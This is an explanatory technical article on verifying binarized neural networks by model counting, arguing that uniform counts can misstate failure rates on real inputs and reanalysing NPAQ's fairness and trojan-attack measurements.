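# The choice of input distribution when verifying binarized neural networks by counting

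## What probability does a model count of a neural network report?

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations take only two values, usually +1 and −1. Since everything that passes between its neurons is a bit, an engineer can write the network out in full as a formula of Boolean logic and put questions about it to logic software. Does any input make the network break a given rule? How many inputs do? The second question belongs to model counting, the computation of how many ways there are to make a formula true. (A "model" in this phrase is a solution of the formula and has nothing to do with machine-learning models.)

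The count divided by the number of possible inputs is the network's failure probability if every possible pattern of input bits is equally likely. Real inputs are never distributed this way. Images of handwritten digits are not random static, and census records are not random combinations of age, job and marital status. An ordinary count does not account for the input distribution, so two networks with the same count can have very different failure rates in use, with one almost never failing and the other failing most of the time.

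### From network to formula

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, introduced these networks to save memory and power. Bit-wise operations replace most of the arithmetic. Their network for handwritten digits ran seven times faster on a graphics processor with a purpose-built routine than with an unoptimized one, with no loss of accuracy. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, mention that such networks have been used in small embedded devices.

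A neuron takes in bits, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results and a constant, and outputs +1 if the total is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Before that last step, a typical network also rescales the total using a few real-valued constants from training (batch normalization). The neuron can still be expressed in Boolean logic, because these constants can only move the point at which the output flips or reverse the direction of the flip.

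Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, work through a neuron with three inputs, each with weight +1. The bias is −2, and the normalization adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2. So the output is on when

(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) × 0.8 + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. The inputs here are +1 or −1. Rewriting them as bits that are 1 or 0 turns the condition into "the number of bits that are on is at least 1.065". That number is whole, so the condition means at least two of the three. Every real number has gone, and the result is still exact.

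Every neuron reduces to a statement of this kind, which Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) write as y ↔ (l1 + … + ln ≥ k). The output bit y is on exactly when at least k of the literals l1 to ln are true. Each literal is an input bit or, where the weight is −1, the negation of one. The last layer picks the class with the highest score, which also reduces to comparisons against a threshold. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to join such pieces into an exact Boolean formula for a deep network. Once a condition describing the forbidden behaviour is added, the solutions of the combined formula give the violation set V, the set of inputs on which the network shows this behaviour.

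Solvers usually take a formula in conjunctive normal form, a long list of short either-or clauses. Translating a network into this form adds one helper variable for each hidden neuron and many more for the small sorting circuits that encode "at least k". These variables don't affect whether a solution exists, but they can make the count wrong. Baluta and colleagues give the example x1 + x3 ≥ 2, which exactly one pair of bits satisfies. The clause version has two solutions because one helper variable can be either on or off.

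The remedy is projected counting, which counts distinct settings of the input bits and ignores how many ways there are to fill in the helper variables. The variables being counted over are called the projection set in *CSB* (2026) and the sampling set in *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018). Baluta and colleagues prove that projected counting gives the correct count for their encoding, because every violating input extends to at least one solution of the clauses and every solution contains a violating input. For a network with n free input bits, the sampling set is those n bits, and the uniform fraction u is the size of V divided by 2^n.

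### How a counter counts

With 100 input bits there are about 1.27 × 10^30 patterns, too many to try one by one. An efficient way to compute the exact count is also unlikely to exist, because Baluta and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard, which means that counting violations of a BNN is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. Their proof builds a BNN whose neurons implement the formula's AND and OR gates.

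Practical tools therefore settle for an estimate with a guarantee. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the counter returns a number c such that

Pr[ |V| / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) |V| ] ≥ 1 − δ.

At the common settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a true count of 9,000 produces an estimate between 5,000 and 16,200 at least four times out of five. The tolerance is relative, so the same guarantee applies to a few thousand violations or to 10^20. In practice, the estimates seem to be much closer than the guarantee requires. When Baluta and colleagues tightened ε from 0.8 to 0.1 on three of their formulas, the counts changed by about a tenth at most, while the running time increased roughly sixteenfold.

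The 1 − δ in this guarantee is the probability, over the counter's random choices, that the count is right. It does not measure how often the network will receive a bad input.

The best-known counter of this kind is ApproxMC, which dates from *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The counter divides the solutions into random cells of roughly equal size and counts only one cell. It picks a random subset of the sampling set and a random bit, then adds the constraint that the XOR of the chosen variables (whether an odd or an even number of them are on) equals that bit. Any given solution satisfies the constraint with probability one half, independently of any other given solution, so each new constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions. After m constraints, one cell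 out of 2^m remains. Once that cell is small enough, which at ε = 0.8 means fewer than about 72 solutions, a satisfiability solver lists the solutions in it and the counter multiplies their number by 2^m. Forty solutions after 20 constraints would give an estimate of 40 × 2^20, or about 42 million. A single estimate can be far off by chance, so the counter repeats the procedure with new random constraints and reports the median.

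Tan and colleagues also proved the guarantee in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. In doing so, they found and fixed minor flaws in the original analysis and some bugs in the code. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) still describes current approximate counters as using XOR constraints to divide the solutions into cells, counting the solutions in one cell, and scaling up. The counting is therefore reliable. But every solution has the same chance of satisfying an XOR constraint, so each adds one to the expected total, whether it is a clean image of a seven or static.

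### NPAQ and its uniform assumption

Most verification of neural networks answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether any small change to a given image makes the network misclassify it. Baluta and colleagues argue that the answer is often uninformative, because training is a statistical process and some bad inputs are to be expected. They argue that it is more useful to know how many there are. Their tool NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier) translates a BNN and a property into clauses and runs ApproxMC on them, so its estimate carries ApproxMC's (ε, δ) guarantee.

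They trained the networks in their benchmark, which later work still uses, on two standard datasets, MNIST and UCI Adult. MNIST holds 60,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. They shrank the images to 10 × 10 and made every pixel black or white, so each image takes up 100 bits. UCI Adult holds 48,842 census records with 14 attributes, such as age, education and occupation, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record takes up 66 bits. Some codes match no category. For example, race has five categories but takes up three bits, which leaves three codes unused. Extra constraints exclude unused codes from the count.

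The 84 networks are small, with one to three internal blocks and between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters. Baluta and colleagues combined them with properties about robustness, fairness and trojans (triggers that an attacker has trained into the network) to get 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 97.1% of these within its limit of 24 hours per formula. It counts over 2^66 inputs for fairness and 2^96 for trojans, where the trigger fixes the remaining pixels. For robustness it counts over at most about 7.5 × 10^7, because only images within a few flipped pixels of a test image are eligible.

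Baluta and colleagues divide the count by 2^n and call the quotient the probability of the event. They acknowledge that giving every input equal weight "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution". Weighted counting would let the user specify a different distribution, and they mention it as promising future work.

The uniform assumption is correct for some questions. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* lists, among the uses of counting, finding the number of keys to a locked circuit that fit a set of observations. If the designer chose the key at random, all those keys are equally likely, whereas some census records are more likely than others.

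Work since NPAQ has made the counting faster and more trustworthy without changing the assumption. Yang and colleagues built a counter that handles "at least k" constraints directly, without translating them into clauses. On 960 robustness formulas from the NPAQ benchmark, it finished 868 within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 770 for ordinary ApproxMC. A version that also writes a certificate for an independent checker produced fully checked answers for 827 of the formulas, compared with 41 for the earlier certified counter. The new counter's theorem, like NPAQ's, is about the plain number of solutions.

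### Weighted counts

The generalization that NPAQ left for later is simple to state. Give every assignment σ of the input bits a weight w(σ), and add up weights where an ordinary counter adds up ones:

W(F) = the sum of w(σ) over all σ that satisfy F.

*Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2014) had already introduced WeightMC, an approximate counter for this sum with the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee. WeightMC needs a bound on the tilt, the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight among the satisfying assignments. If the weights of all assignments, satisfying or not, sum to 1, they form a probability distribution, and W(F) is the probability of a violation under that distribution. Otherwise, W(F) must be divided by the total weight to give a probability.

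The simplest way to supply weights is to use literal weights, which take one number p per bit. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives a variable weight p when it is on and 1 − p when it is off, and defines the weight of an assignment as the product over its variables. *On Continuous Local BDD-Based Search for Hybrid SAT Solving* (2020) states explicitly that W(F) is then the probability that the formula is true when each bit is an independent coin flip with its own bias. The uniform fraction u is the weighted count W(F) with every p equal to one half, since each of the 2^n patterns then weighs 1/2^n.

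The verifier computes W(F), the probability of a violation under the input model, which is the explicit distribution that the weights describe. The user wants to know the probability of a violation under the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of inputs the network receives in use. Nobody knows the deployment distribution exactly, and W(F) applies to deployment only to the extent that the input model resembles it.

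### Three inputs and one violation

The three-input neuron worked out earlier can be treated as a complete network. Its output is 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are on. Suppose the output must never be 1 while x1 is off. The output is 1 for four patterns, (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), and x1 is off only in (0,1,1). So V has one member, the count is 1, and u = 1/8.

Now suppose the bits are independent but biased. If x1 is on with probability 0.9, and x2 and x3 with probability 0.1 each, the violating pattern has probability (1 − 0.9) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If x1 is on with probability 0.1, and x2 and x3 with probability 0.9 each, the pattern has probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

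| P(x1 on) | P(x2 on) | P(x3 on) | Count | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729 |

The network, the rule and the formula are the same throughout. Approximation introduces no error here, because ApproxMC lists the solutions when there are so few and returns exactly 1. An engineer who reads 1/8 as a failure rate overstates the risk by a factor of 125 if x1 is usually on and the other two bits are usually off. If x1 is usually off and the others are usually on, the engineer understates the risk, because the network fails nearly three times in four.

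## Which inputs does a uniform count weight most?

In the three-input example, every pattern had a weight of 1/8, and a reader could list all eight. With 100 pixels the weights are still equal, but nearly all of the total weight falls on images that nobody would give to a digit classifier.

### A hundred coin tosses

Tossing a fair coin for each pixel of a 10 × 10 black-and-white image, and lighting the pixel on heads, makes every pattern equally likely. The number of lit pixels then averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. About 96% of patterns have between 40 and 60 lit pixels, and they look like television static. Only about one pattern in 1.8 billion has 20 or fewer.

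Handwritten digits have far fewer lit pixels than static. An MNIST digit in the original 28 × 28 format has 150 non-zero pixels on average, according to *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013). This is 19% of the frame and includes the faint grey edges of strokes. *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) reports an average of 100 lit pixels after cropping the empty margin and keeping only pixels above half brightness, which is a quarter of the cropped image and 13% of the full frame. At the full-frame proportions, a 10 × 10 digit would have 13 to 19 lit pixels. NPAQ's digits may have somewhat more, because shrinking an image spreads its strokes into neighbouring pixels and the result depends on the threshold. But even if they averaged 25, the patterns with 25 or fewer lit pixels would make up only 2.8 × 10^-7 of all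 10 × 10 patterns.

Suppose a network breaks a rule on every image with 20 or fewer lit pixels and on no others. It would probably break the rule on most real digits. The violation set V would have about 7 × 10^20 members, but the uniform fraction u would be only 6 × 10^-10.

Even among patterns with only 15 lit pixels, most are scattered specks rather than digits. If all 60,000 MNIST images remained distinct after shrinking, they would make up about 5 × 10^-26 of all possible patterns.

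For any image of 100 binary pixels, 100 other images differ from it in one pixel, and about 10^29 differ in fifty. If the image is a clean seven, for example, about 96% of all possible inputs differ from it in 40 to 60 pixels. A uniform count over all inputs therefore mostly counts images that don't resemble that seven or any other digit.

The mismatch gets worse as the number of pixels grows. At 28 × 28 pixels, all but about two in a hundred million patterns have between 40% and 60% of their pixels lit.

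The network assigns a digit to every image of static, although no digit is correct. The requirement "classify correctly" therefore makes no sense for these images, although a rule such as "never output 5 when this corner is lit" still applies.

### Equal shares of what?

For images, each bit is one pixel, so weighting every input equally at least has an obvious meaning. Census records have no such natural unit, so someone has to decide how to encode a person's age, race and occupation as bits. The weight a uniform count gives to different kinds of people depends on that decision.

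Baluta and colleagues gave each attribute the smallest number of bits that can hold its categories, so some codes, such as three of the eight for race, represent no category. If all eight had equal weight, 3/8 of the count would come from records with an unused race code, for which the network's output is an incidental result of training. The project page, *NPAQ*, lists the constraints that rule such codes out. They allow seven of the eight codes for marital status, 15 of the 16 for occupation, six of the eight for relationship and five of the eight for race. Together, these four constraints alone remove about 62% of all bit patterns.

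At least three distributions could be called uniform or representative: equal weight for every bit pattern, equal weight for every valid combination of categories, and equal weight for every record in the dataset. These distributions differ greatly. The records come from a United States census survey, and the people in them are mostly white, mostly male and nearly all born in the United States.

| Value | Share of bit patterns | Share of valid combinations | Share of actual records |
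|---|---|---|---|
| Race: white | 12.5% | 20% | about 86% |
| Sex: female | 50% | 50% | about 33% |
| Native country: United States | 1.6% | 2.4% | about 90% |

The gap grows when attributes combine. White people born in the United States make up at least three quarters of the records. They make up about 0.5% of the valid combinations, since 1/5 × 1/41 is roughly 1/200. (The dataset lists 41 countries.)

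Excluding invalid codes removes one source of arbitrariness. If an engineer had given race five bits, one per category, with exactly one of them on, excluding the 27 invalid patterns would again give each race a share of 1/5. But the exclusion can't determine what counts as a category, which matters a lot for numerical attributes. Five of the 14 attributes are numerical, and Baluta and colleagues divided each into groups by how far values deviate from the norm.

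Suppose age has four groups: 17–30, 31–45, 46–60 and over 60. A network breaks some rule for everyone over 60 and for nobody else, so u = 1/4. If the engineer splits the last group at 75, the network breaks the rule for two groups out of five and u rises to 2/5, although the network treats every person as before. Moving a boundary has a similar effect. If the last group starts at 76 instead of 61, people over 75 get a quarter of the total weight, however few they are.

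### Whom do NPAQ's fairness percentages describe?

Baluta and colleagues used this encoding to measure how much a person's sex, race or marital status affects a network's income predictions. Their formula contains two copies of the network, which receive the same record except for one attribute, such as "female" in the first and "male" in the second. NPAQ then counts the records for which the prediction stays the same, those for which it rises from below $50,000 to above, and those for which it falls. Asking these three questions about three attributes in four networks required 36 formulas.

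The results below are percentages, rounded to one decimal place, in the order unchanged / higher / lower.

| Neurons in each block | Married to divorced | Female to male | White to Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.2 / 0.0 / 10.8 | 89.2 / 9.1 / 2.1 | 84.9 / 5.6 / 9.2 |
| 50, 20 | 76.6 / 4.1 / 20.1 | 74.9 / 18.7 / 6.6 | 79.8 / 14.3 / 8.6 |
| 100, 50 | 72.5 / 4.4 / 21.9 | 80.0 / 9.3 / 12.1 | 78.2 / 6.2 / 18.6 |
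| 200, 100, 100 | 81.8 / 3.8 / 13.8 | 83.9 / 5.8 / 10.2 | 82.2 / 5.8 / 10.4 |

The three figures in a cell add up to between about 98 and 103, not exactly 100, because each comes from a separate approximate count. On average, changing one attribute changes the prediction for 19% of inputs. One sentence in the paper reverses the effect of divorce. It describes a change from low to high income in all four networks, but the figures mostly show changes from high to low.

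These are percentages of valid combinations, though Baluta and colleagues call them percentages of "individuals". The totals follow from the counts that the paper gives elsewhere for the second network. Changing female to male raises the predicted income for about 1.6 × 10^18 combinations of the other attributes. That is 18.7% of the total, so the total is about 8.5 × 10^18. The same division gives totals of 3.4 × 10^18 for race and 2.4 × 10^18 for marital status. These three totals are a half, a fifth and a seventh of 1.7 × 10^19, as expected if there are 1.7 × 10^19 valid records and each comparison fixes an attribute with two, five or seven values.

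The dataset contains one record for every 350 trillion inputs that the count covers. For the first network, the 89.2% in the female-to-male column is the share of combinations permitted by the encoding for which sex makes no difference. The share among the people surveyed could be much higher or much lower.

The listed constraints restrict one attribute at a time, so some of the combinations have attributes that contradict each other. "Relationship" has six values, including husband and wife, and changing a person's sex does not change this value. A third of the pairs in the female-to-male comparison therefore include a female husband or a male wife, which this 1994 survey almost never records. Likewise, a third of the pairs in the marriage comparison include someone who is divorced and also a husband or wife.

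The direction of the bias also differs between the networks. Changing female to male mostly raises the predicted income in the first two networks and mostly lowers it in the last two. All four were trained on the same records, in which men earn more. Plausibly, the training data constrained the networks only near real records, and their behaviour on the other combinations, which make up most of the count, is largely a by-product of training. Someone could check this without a model counter by changing the sex in each of the 48,842 real records and running the networks on the results.

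None of this makes the study's counts wrong. They show that each network's formula depends on sex, race and marital status over a large part of its domain, which is useful to a company that wants no such dependence anywhere. They don't measure how many applicants would receive a different decision.

### Constraints are weights of 0 and 1

The exclusion of invalid codes is already a small step away from uniform counting. It gives every forbidden input a weight of 0 and every permitted one a weight of 1. If C is the set of permitted inputs, the weighted count W(F) is the number of members of V that also lie in C, and the probability of a violation is

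|V ∩ C| / |C|.

An ordinary counter can handle this unchanged. The engineer adds the constraints to the formula, so forbidden inputs are no longer solutions. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sets up the general case this way, joining a precondition on the inputs to the network and to the negation of the desired property. It describes the resulting estimate as the probability that a valid input leads to a violation, which is correct if all valid inputs are equally likely.

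The count should be divided by the number of valid combinations. In the female-to-male comparison, fixing sex leaves 65 free bits with 2^65 patterns, about 4.3 times the number of valid combinations. Dividing by 2^65 would reduce the 89.2% to about 21%. For census records, the number of valid combinations is simply the product of the numbers of categories. With more complicated constraints, the size of C may also require an approximate count, and then the errors compound. At ε = 0.8, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, so their quotient is only within a factor of 3.24. If each count can fail with probability 0.2, the guarantee for the quotient holds with probability at least 0.6 rather than 0.8.

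Weights of 0 and 1 can express many restrictions on the inputs. They can exclude records of a female husband or fix the pixels of a trojan trigger. NPAQ's robustness counts use them to exclude every image that differs from a given test image by more than a few pixels. They could also exclude images that look like static by permitting at most 25 lit pixels. This constraint is easy to add because it has the same form as a neuron's "at least k" condition, with the inequality reversed.

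If a constraint rules out some inputs, the count is still uniform over the rest. Of the images with at most 25 lit pixels, about two thirds have exactly 25, because there are many more ways to place 25 lit pixels than 15. In nearly all of these images, the lit pixels are still scattered specks rather than strokes. In the census data, a constraint can make white people more common than other groups only by forbidding some of the other groups' combinations of attributes, for example by allowing them a single occupation. Changing the groups' shares while keeping every valid combination requires weights between 0 and 1.

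### The case for counting every input

A number that doesn't depend on data is useful because someone has to choose any input model, and the choice can be wrong or self-serving. Two laboratories with different test sets can disagree about whose is more realistic, but given the same network, encoding and constraints, they will agree on the uniform count, up to the counter's tolerance.

A test set also doesn't measure how a network behaves on inputs unlike those in the set. Baluta and colleagues raise this point about trojan attacks, whose success researchers usually measure by stamping the trigger on test images. They trained 20 trojaned networks and saved each one at three stages of training. For each network, they picked the stage at which the attack was most successful, once by the share of stamped test images that the network assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and once by NPAQ's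 estimate of that share over all 2^96 images with the trigger. The two choices matched for only 10 of the 20 networks.

This shows that the two measures differ, but not that the uniform one is better. The test images are the better guide for an attacker who plans to put the trigger on pictures of real digits. An operator who worries about unfamiliar inputs is probably thinking of smudged digits, unusual handwriting or a dirty lens. A uniform count includes all of these but gives them almost no weight, because images of static vastly outnumber them. A network could fail on every smudged digit without any visible change in u.

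Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that quantitative guarantees are essential for certifying components of self-driving cars against standards that specify failure rates. Their tool, BNNQuanalyst, represents a network and a region of inputs as a decision diagram, a compact graph, and computes exact counts from it. It handles networks with up to 784 inputs, and on robustness questions it was hundreds of times faster on average than the approximate approach. But an exact count gives each input in the region the same weight, while a failure rate on the road depends on how often the car's sensors deliver each input.

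The weights don't matter when the count is zero. V is then empty, so the network never breaks the rule on any permitted input, and the probability of a violation is zero under every distribution over those inputs. If V has even one member, the network fails every time under the distribution that always produces that input.

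## How far can a uniform fraction be from the rate on real inputs?

Real inputs are spread over many patterns, so their distribution can't put all its probability on a very small violation set V. A small enough uniform fraction u therefore limits the failure rate, but the limit is so loose that a u of 1%, or even one in a billion, usually doesn't rule out any failure rate.

### A bound from the likeliest input

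Let D be the distribution of the inputs, with D(x) the probability of a particular input x. The probability of a violation, D(V), is the sum of D(x) over the members of V. There are u · 2^n of them, and none is likelier than the likeliest input of all, so

D(V) ≤ u · 2^n · max D(x).

Computer scientists usually write this with the min-entropy H = −log2 max D(x), which measures in bits how hard the likeliest input is to guess. If that input turns up once in 1,024 draws, H is 10. The bound becomes

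D(V) ≤ u · 2^(n − H).

*Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions* (2026) uses the term entropy deficiency for n − H, the number of bits by which D falls short of uniform. The uniform distribution has a deficiency of 0, so the bound equals u. Each bit of deficiency doubles the bound, and the bound is below 1 only when V has fewer than 2^H members.

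Cryptographers use this inequality too. Security proofs often assume that a secret key is uniformly random, but keys derived from fingerprints or physical noise are not. In *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, Dodis and Yu (2012) prove that for tasks such as forging a signature, an entropy deficiency of d bits multiplies an attacker's chance of success by at most 2^d. Their one-line proof is the argument above, except that each key is assigned the attacker's chance of success with that key, rather than a 1 if it is in V and a 0 if it is not.

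One of their examples is a message authentication code, a short tag that lets the receiver detect a forged message. With a uniform key of m bits, an attacker forges a tag with probability 2^(−m/2). For a 256-bit key that is 2^−128, and a deficiency of 20 bits raises it to at most 2^−108, which is still negligible. The bound works well here because the initial probability is tiny and the deficiency is small, but usually neither is true for an image classifier. Cryptographers can also pass a weak key through an extractor, a function whose output is close to uniform. An engineer can't do this to a handwritten digit, because the network has to classify the digit itself.

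Shannon entropy, which averages over all inputs, can't replace min-entropy in this bound. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, describes a source that produces a string of n zeros with probability 0.99 and a uniformly random string otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is at least 0.01n bits, but its min-entropy is below one bit however long the string is. If a camera produces frames this way, and the network fails only on the all-black frame, then u is 2^−n and the failure rate is about 99%.

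### The worst case for 100 pixels

The bound treats every violating input as if it were as likely as the most likely one. In the exact worst case for a given u, V consists of the u · 2^n most likely inputs. This makes D(V) as large as possible, because replacing any of them with a less likely input would lower it.

In an image of 100 independent pixels, each lit with probability 0.2, about as many pixels are lit as in a handwritten digit. An image with k lit pixels has probability 0.2^k × 0.8^(100−k), so each additional lit pixel divides its probability by four. The most likely image is therefore entirely dark, and the worst V contains the darkest images.

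| Images in V | Uniform fraction u | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 pixels lit | 1.5 × 10^-17 | 0.6% |
| At most 15 | 2.4 × 10^-13 | 12.9% |
| At most 20 | 5.6 × 10^-10 | 55.9% |
| At most 25 | 2.8 × 10^-7 | 91.3% |
| At most 30 | 3.9 × 10^-5 | 99.4% |
| More than 30 | 0.99996 | 0.6% |

A network that fails on every image with at most 30 lit pixels has a uniform fraction of about 0.004% but fails on 99.4% of real inputs. A network that fails on all the other images has a uniform fraction of 99.996% but fails on 0.6% of real inputs. Someone who chose the network with the lower count would get the one that fails more often on real inputs.

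The min-entropy bound is uninformative for both networks. The dark image has probability 0.8^100, or about 2 × 10^-10, so H is 32.2 bits and the deficiency is 67.8. The bound is below 1 only when u is below about 2^−68, which means that fewer than five billion of the 1.27 × 10^30 images violate the rule. For the images with at most 30 lit pixels, the bound on the probability of a violation is 10^16.

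Dodis and Yu also prove a second inequality, which is tighter here. It replaces min-entropy with collision entropy, H2 = −log2 of the sum of D(x)² over all x. That sum is the probability that two independent draws from D are identical. For a violation set, the inequality reads

D(V) ≤ √(u · 2^(n − H2)).

Each pixel contributes a factor of 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 to the sum, so H2 is 55.6 bits, and the bound is informative only when u is below 4.4 × 10^-14. In the first row of the table, the bound is 1.9% and the true value is 0.6%. In the second row, the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless.

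Verifiers report fractions far larger than any of these thresholds. The smallest in NPAQ's trojan study is 0.15%. If each of 100 pixels is lit with probability 0.2, a uniform fraction of 0.15% is compatible with any failure rate from practically zero to more than 99.9%.

Assuming independent pixels is also generous, because it spreads probability far more widely than the distribution of real digits does. If D gave equal probability to 10,000 test images and none to anything else, both bounds would be informative only if V had fewer than 10,000 members.

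### What decides the size of the gap

The bounds allow for the worst V, and a real network's V may be nothing like it. The exact relation between the two figures is

D(V) = u × (the average of 2^n · D(x) over the members of V).

The quantity being averaged is an input's probability under D divided by its probability under the uniform distribution. Importance weighting uses the same ratio to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. The uniform fraction is therefore correct whenever the inputs in V have an average probability of 2^−n under D, even if D is far from uniform. The count alone doesn't show whether this holds, because it doesn't identify the inputs in V.

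The largest difference between D(V) and u that any V can produce is the statistical distance between D and the uniform distribution. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no input is possible under both. In the 100-pixel example, the difference is largest when V is the set of images with at most 33 lit pixels. This set has probability 99.93% under D and 0.04% under the uniform distribution, so the distance is about 0.999.

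### A count of zero

If the count of violating inputs is exactly zero, the violation rate is zero under every input distribution. With ApproxMC, a zero count also involves no random estimation, because the satisfiability solver has proved that no violating input exists.

A zero count can be useful even if it covers only part of the input space. If the count is zero inside a region C, then every violation lies outside C, and

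D(V) ≤ 1 − D(C).

If the 100-pixel network never breaks the rule on images with at most 30 lit pixels, its failure rate is at most 0.6%, whatever it does on other images. An engineer who doesn't know D can estimate D(C) by measuring the share of recorded real inputs that fall inside C. This doesn't require labeling the inputs or running the network on them.

For images, a good choice of C would contain nearly all real images and little random noise, but such a region is hard to describe with a few constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes defining the region with a second neural network. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct its input, tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the verifier considers only images with a small reconstruction error. Without such a restriction, a verifier's counterexamples for a digit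 classifier are often random noise. *VeriFlow* (2024) restricts the search to inputs to which a learned model of the data assigns a high density. Both tools look for one counterexample rather than counting them all, but a proof that the region contains none is a count of zero. How useful that proof is for D depends on how many real inputs the learned region leaves out.

A count of zero is also reliable only if the network has been translated correctly into logic. *QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) translates a trained model into a C program, turns the program into a Boolean formula and counts the formula's solutions. The paper applies this method to a small network trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. For one of nine safety properties, the count of violating inputs was zero, but the test set of 162,096 inputs contained a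 violation. This would be impossible if the formula described the same network and property as the test. Running the original network on recorded inputs takes little compute and can catch such errors.

### Do violations lie close to most inputs?

A nonzero uniform fraction does limit how many bits have to be flipped to bring half of all possible inputs into V. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) show in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of all n-bit patterns, then for large n, flipping at most about 1.17√n bits is enough to turn half of all patterns into misclassified ones. For 100 binary pixels, their theorem gives 12 flips.

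This holds for every classifier and every task because it follows from the geometry of bit patterns. Of all sets of a given size, a ball (all patterns within some number of flips of a centre) has the fewest other patterns nearby. Half of all patterns are within 12 flips of a ball that contains 1% of them, so at least half are within 12 flips of any other set of that size.

The result doesn't carry over to digits, because nearly all of the patterns it counts are static. A network that fails on every image with at least 62 lit pixels has a uniform fraction of about 1%. Twelve flips are enough to make it fail on half of all patterns, but a digit with 15 lit pixels needs 47. Diochnos and colleagues say that their results don't cover the distributions that generate images or voices. They present the results as a first step and hope that similar geometric inequalities hold for real data.

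### Trojaned networks measured both ways

The trojan study by Baluta and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on the size of the gap for real BNNs, because it reports both the uniform fraction and the rate on real inputs for the same networks. To plant a trojan, they picked some internal neurons at random and searched for a trigger pattern that maximized those neurons' outputs. Then they retrained the network to assign images with the trigger to a target digit and to classify normal images correctly. The 20 networks cover four architectures and five target digits (0, 1, 4, 5 and 9), or 60 networks if each is counted separately after 1, 10 and 30 epochs of training.

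For each one, the first figure is the share of test images with the four-pixel trigger that the network assigned to the target, and the second is the same share for all possible images with the trigger. NPAQ timed out on five of the 60, all with the largest architecture.

| Neurons in each block | Target digit | Epoch | Share of all images with the trigger | Share of test images with the trigger |
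|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 70.31% | 74.20% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 0.19% | 77.70% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 25.39% | 11.96% |

In the first row, the uniform and test figures nearly agree. In the second, the test figure is about 400 times the uniform one. In the third, the uniform figure is larger. NPAQ's tolerance can't explain the gaps in the last two rows, because even an error of the full factor of 1.8 would put the true uniform figure at about 0.34% in the second row and 14% in the third.

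The first row is not typical. The figure for test images is higher than the figure for all images in 51 of the 55 networks that have both, and the medians are 53% and 8%. The rank correlation between the two figures is 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One network, the largest with target 5, had a trojan that barely worked on test images at any stage, but leaving out its three versions raises the correlation only to 0.19. Neither value is precise, because the 55 networks come from just 20 training runs, but a strong positive relation would be hard to reconcile with either value.

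Baluta and colleagues emphasise instead that the two figures pick the same best epoch for only 10 of the 20 networks. One of those agreements is automatic, because NPAQ solved only one of that network's three formulas, and choosing at random would produce seven or eight in total. The guarantee settles which of two true counts is larger only if their estimates differ by a factor of more than 3.24, and the leading epoch is that far ahead in only three networks. NPAQ's estimates are usually much closer to the true counts than the guarantee requires, so most of its choices are probably right. Still, the rank correlation is better evidence than the 10 agreements.

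### Did the trojan fail to generalise?

Baluta and colleagues conclude that a trojan's success on test images differs significantly from its success on images outside the test distribution. On this reading, the network in the second row learned to react to the trigger on digits but not on images in general, a limit of the attack that can be seen from the count but not from the test set.

The uniform figure may instead mostly measure how the network classifies static, with or without the trigger. If the trigger had no effect on static and the network spread its labels evenly, each target would get 10%. The uniform figure is below 10% in 32 of the 55 networks.

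The averages for each target digit also point this way.

| Target digit | Average share of all images with the trigger | Average share of test images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 24.2% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 43.9% |
| 9 | 3.2% | 50.0% |

The attack works about equally well for every target on test images, but over all possible images the average for target 1 is more than seven times that for target 9. A simple explanation is that these networks tend to label static as a 1 or a 5 and rarely as a 9, whatever the four trigger pixels are.

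Training also moved the two figures in different directions. Of the 16 networks with both counts, 14 had a higher test figure after 30 epochs than after one, so the extra training made the trojan work better on digits. The uniform figure, which depends on how the networks label static, rose in only five networks and fell in 10.

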